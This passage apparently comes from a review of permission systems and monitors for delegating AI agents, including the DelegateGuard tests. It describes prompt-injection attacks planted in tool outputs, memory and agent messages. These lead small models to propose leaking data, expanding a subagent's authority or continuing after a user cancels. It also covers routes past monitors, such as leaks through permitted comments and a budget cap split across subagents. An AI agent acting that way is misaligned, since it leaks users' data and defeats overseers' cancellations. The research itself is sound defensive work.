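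Software makes that enforcement easier. A monitor rejects any call that arrives without a valid grant, whether a subagent or a simple script sent it, so unlike Hudson's and Nayebi's rules, it does not depend on recognising when an agent has created another one. It works only if every call must pass through it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend also blocking direct network connections, since a subagent with its own route to the internet could bypass the monitor.

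### What the tests found

Most of the safety results come from Tran-Truong and colleagues. They set up five office tasks, such as sorting email and reviewing code, and put a malicious instruction in a tool's output, a shared memory or a message from another agent. The instruction told the agent to send data outside, to give a subagent extra authority, or to keep working after the user had cancelled. The combinations make 45 attacks (5 tasks × 3 locations × 3 instructions), each with a matching harmless task.

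When the researchers wrote the agents' actions by hand, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless tasks. This test checked only whether the code follows the rules, since each attack required something the grant did not contain and was therefore certain to be blocked if the code worked. The next test used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. The monitor blocked all of these proposals. Larger and newer models may resist more often, but the monitor's decision does not depend on whether the model resists.

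In a more realistic test, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages over several turns and try again after a refusal. Half of the 90 runs included an attack. Data leaked in 38 of those 45 runs without the monitor and in nine with it. The agents still completed all the harmless tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The monitor allowed the comment because the agent had permission to post there.

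Tran-Truong and colleagues then compared several safeguards on 26 attacks, most of which stayed inside the agent's granted authority.

| Safeguard | Attacks that leaked data, out of 26 | Harmless tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard's system of grants did no better than a fixed list on this measure, but it did better in two other tests. It blocked all five actions that an agent attempted after the user had cancelled, and all five in which the agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed all ten.

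The results also depend on the first grant in the chain. When one convenient outside address was added to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. Attenuation keeps a mistake in the first grant from growing further down the chain, but it can't correct it.

*Overlaying Governance* tests how fast its permission checks run, using 1,000 operations on each of 13 artificial datasets, the largest of which has about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than seven milliseconds. On the larger datasets, the average check took about twice as long as it did without the extra rules. These results suggest that a company could check every call without long delays, but the tests included no attacks.

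### What permissions cannot do

The leaks in code review follow from a general limit that Tran-Truong and colleagues prove. A monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose and where the data is going, but not the content or amount of the data, cannot allow a harmless comment without also allowing one that contains a secret. They conclude that wherever outsiders can read an authorised destination, designers also need a check on the content.

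The total amount matters even when no single step contains a secret. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a travel agent that may rebook a trip by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. If a meeting moves and the agent rebooks 100 people at an extra 190 each, the company spends an extra 19,000 even though every booking is within the limit.

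They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence. If *D*ⱼ is the set of actions that the agent may take at step *j*, a sequence (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) is permissible only if

*a*ⱼ ∈ *D*ⱼ for every *j*, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) holds.

*G* can include rules about order, who does what, and cumulative risk. For example, it may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. In the travel example, *G* might cap the total extra cost at 1,000, which would stop the agent after five bookings. Such a cap is like a budget for the whole walk towards the red button, rather than for each step.

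Delegation makes a cap on total spending harder to enforce. The travel agent could start ten subagents and let each spend up to 200 extra per booking. Each grant stays within the agent's own permissions, as attenuation requires, but nothing limits the number of bookings. Copying the cap of 1,000 into every grant would let the ten subagents spend 10,000 in total, the same problem as with copied impact limits, so every agent in the chain has to draw on one shared total.

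Unlike money, most effects are hard to add up. To limit cumulative risk, designers need a number for how much each step adds, which an impact measure is supposed to provide. Tomašev and colleagues take a rougher approach that ties an agent's permissions to the stakes. An agent may hold standing permission for routine tasks that people can easily reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it receives permission only for the duration of the task, and a human may have to approve it. A long series of minor, reversible steps could still pass as routine. Asking a human about each step creates another problem, because people who see too many requests start approving them mechanically, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

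An assistant allowed to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out relationships that none of these sources reveals alone. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be permitted, but doing one after the other can leak the file. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents are limiting such combinations and checking each call as the agent makes it.

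Attenuation also covers only the authority that one agent passes to another. When the office agent fills the disk with temporary files and triggers an emergency clean-up, it delegates nothing. The maintenance system deletes the files under its own authority, which an administrator granted it long before. The logs would show only permitted actions, so the designers would again have to compare what happens with and without the agent.

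That comparison is harder still when the systems belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. It warns that failures between agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If the formatter in the contract example passed its work to another company's agent, the user's cancellation would stop that agent only if the other company's systems acted on it.
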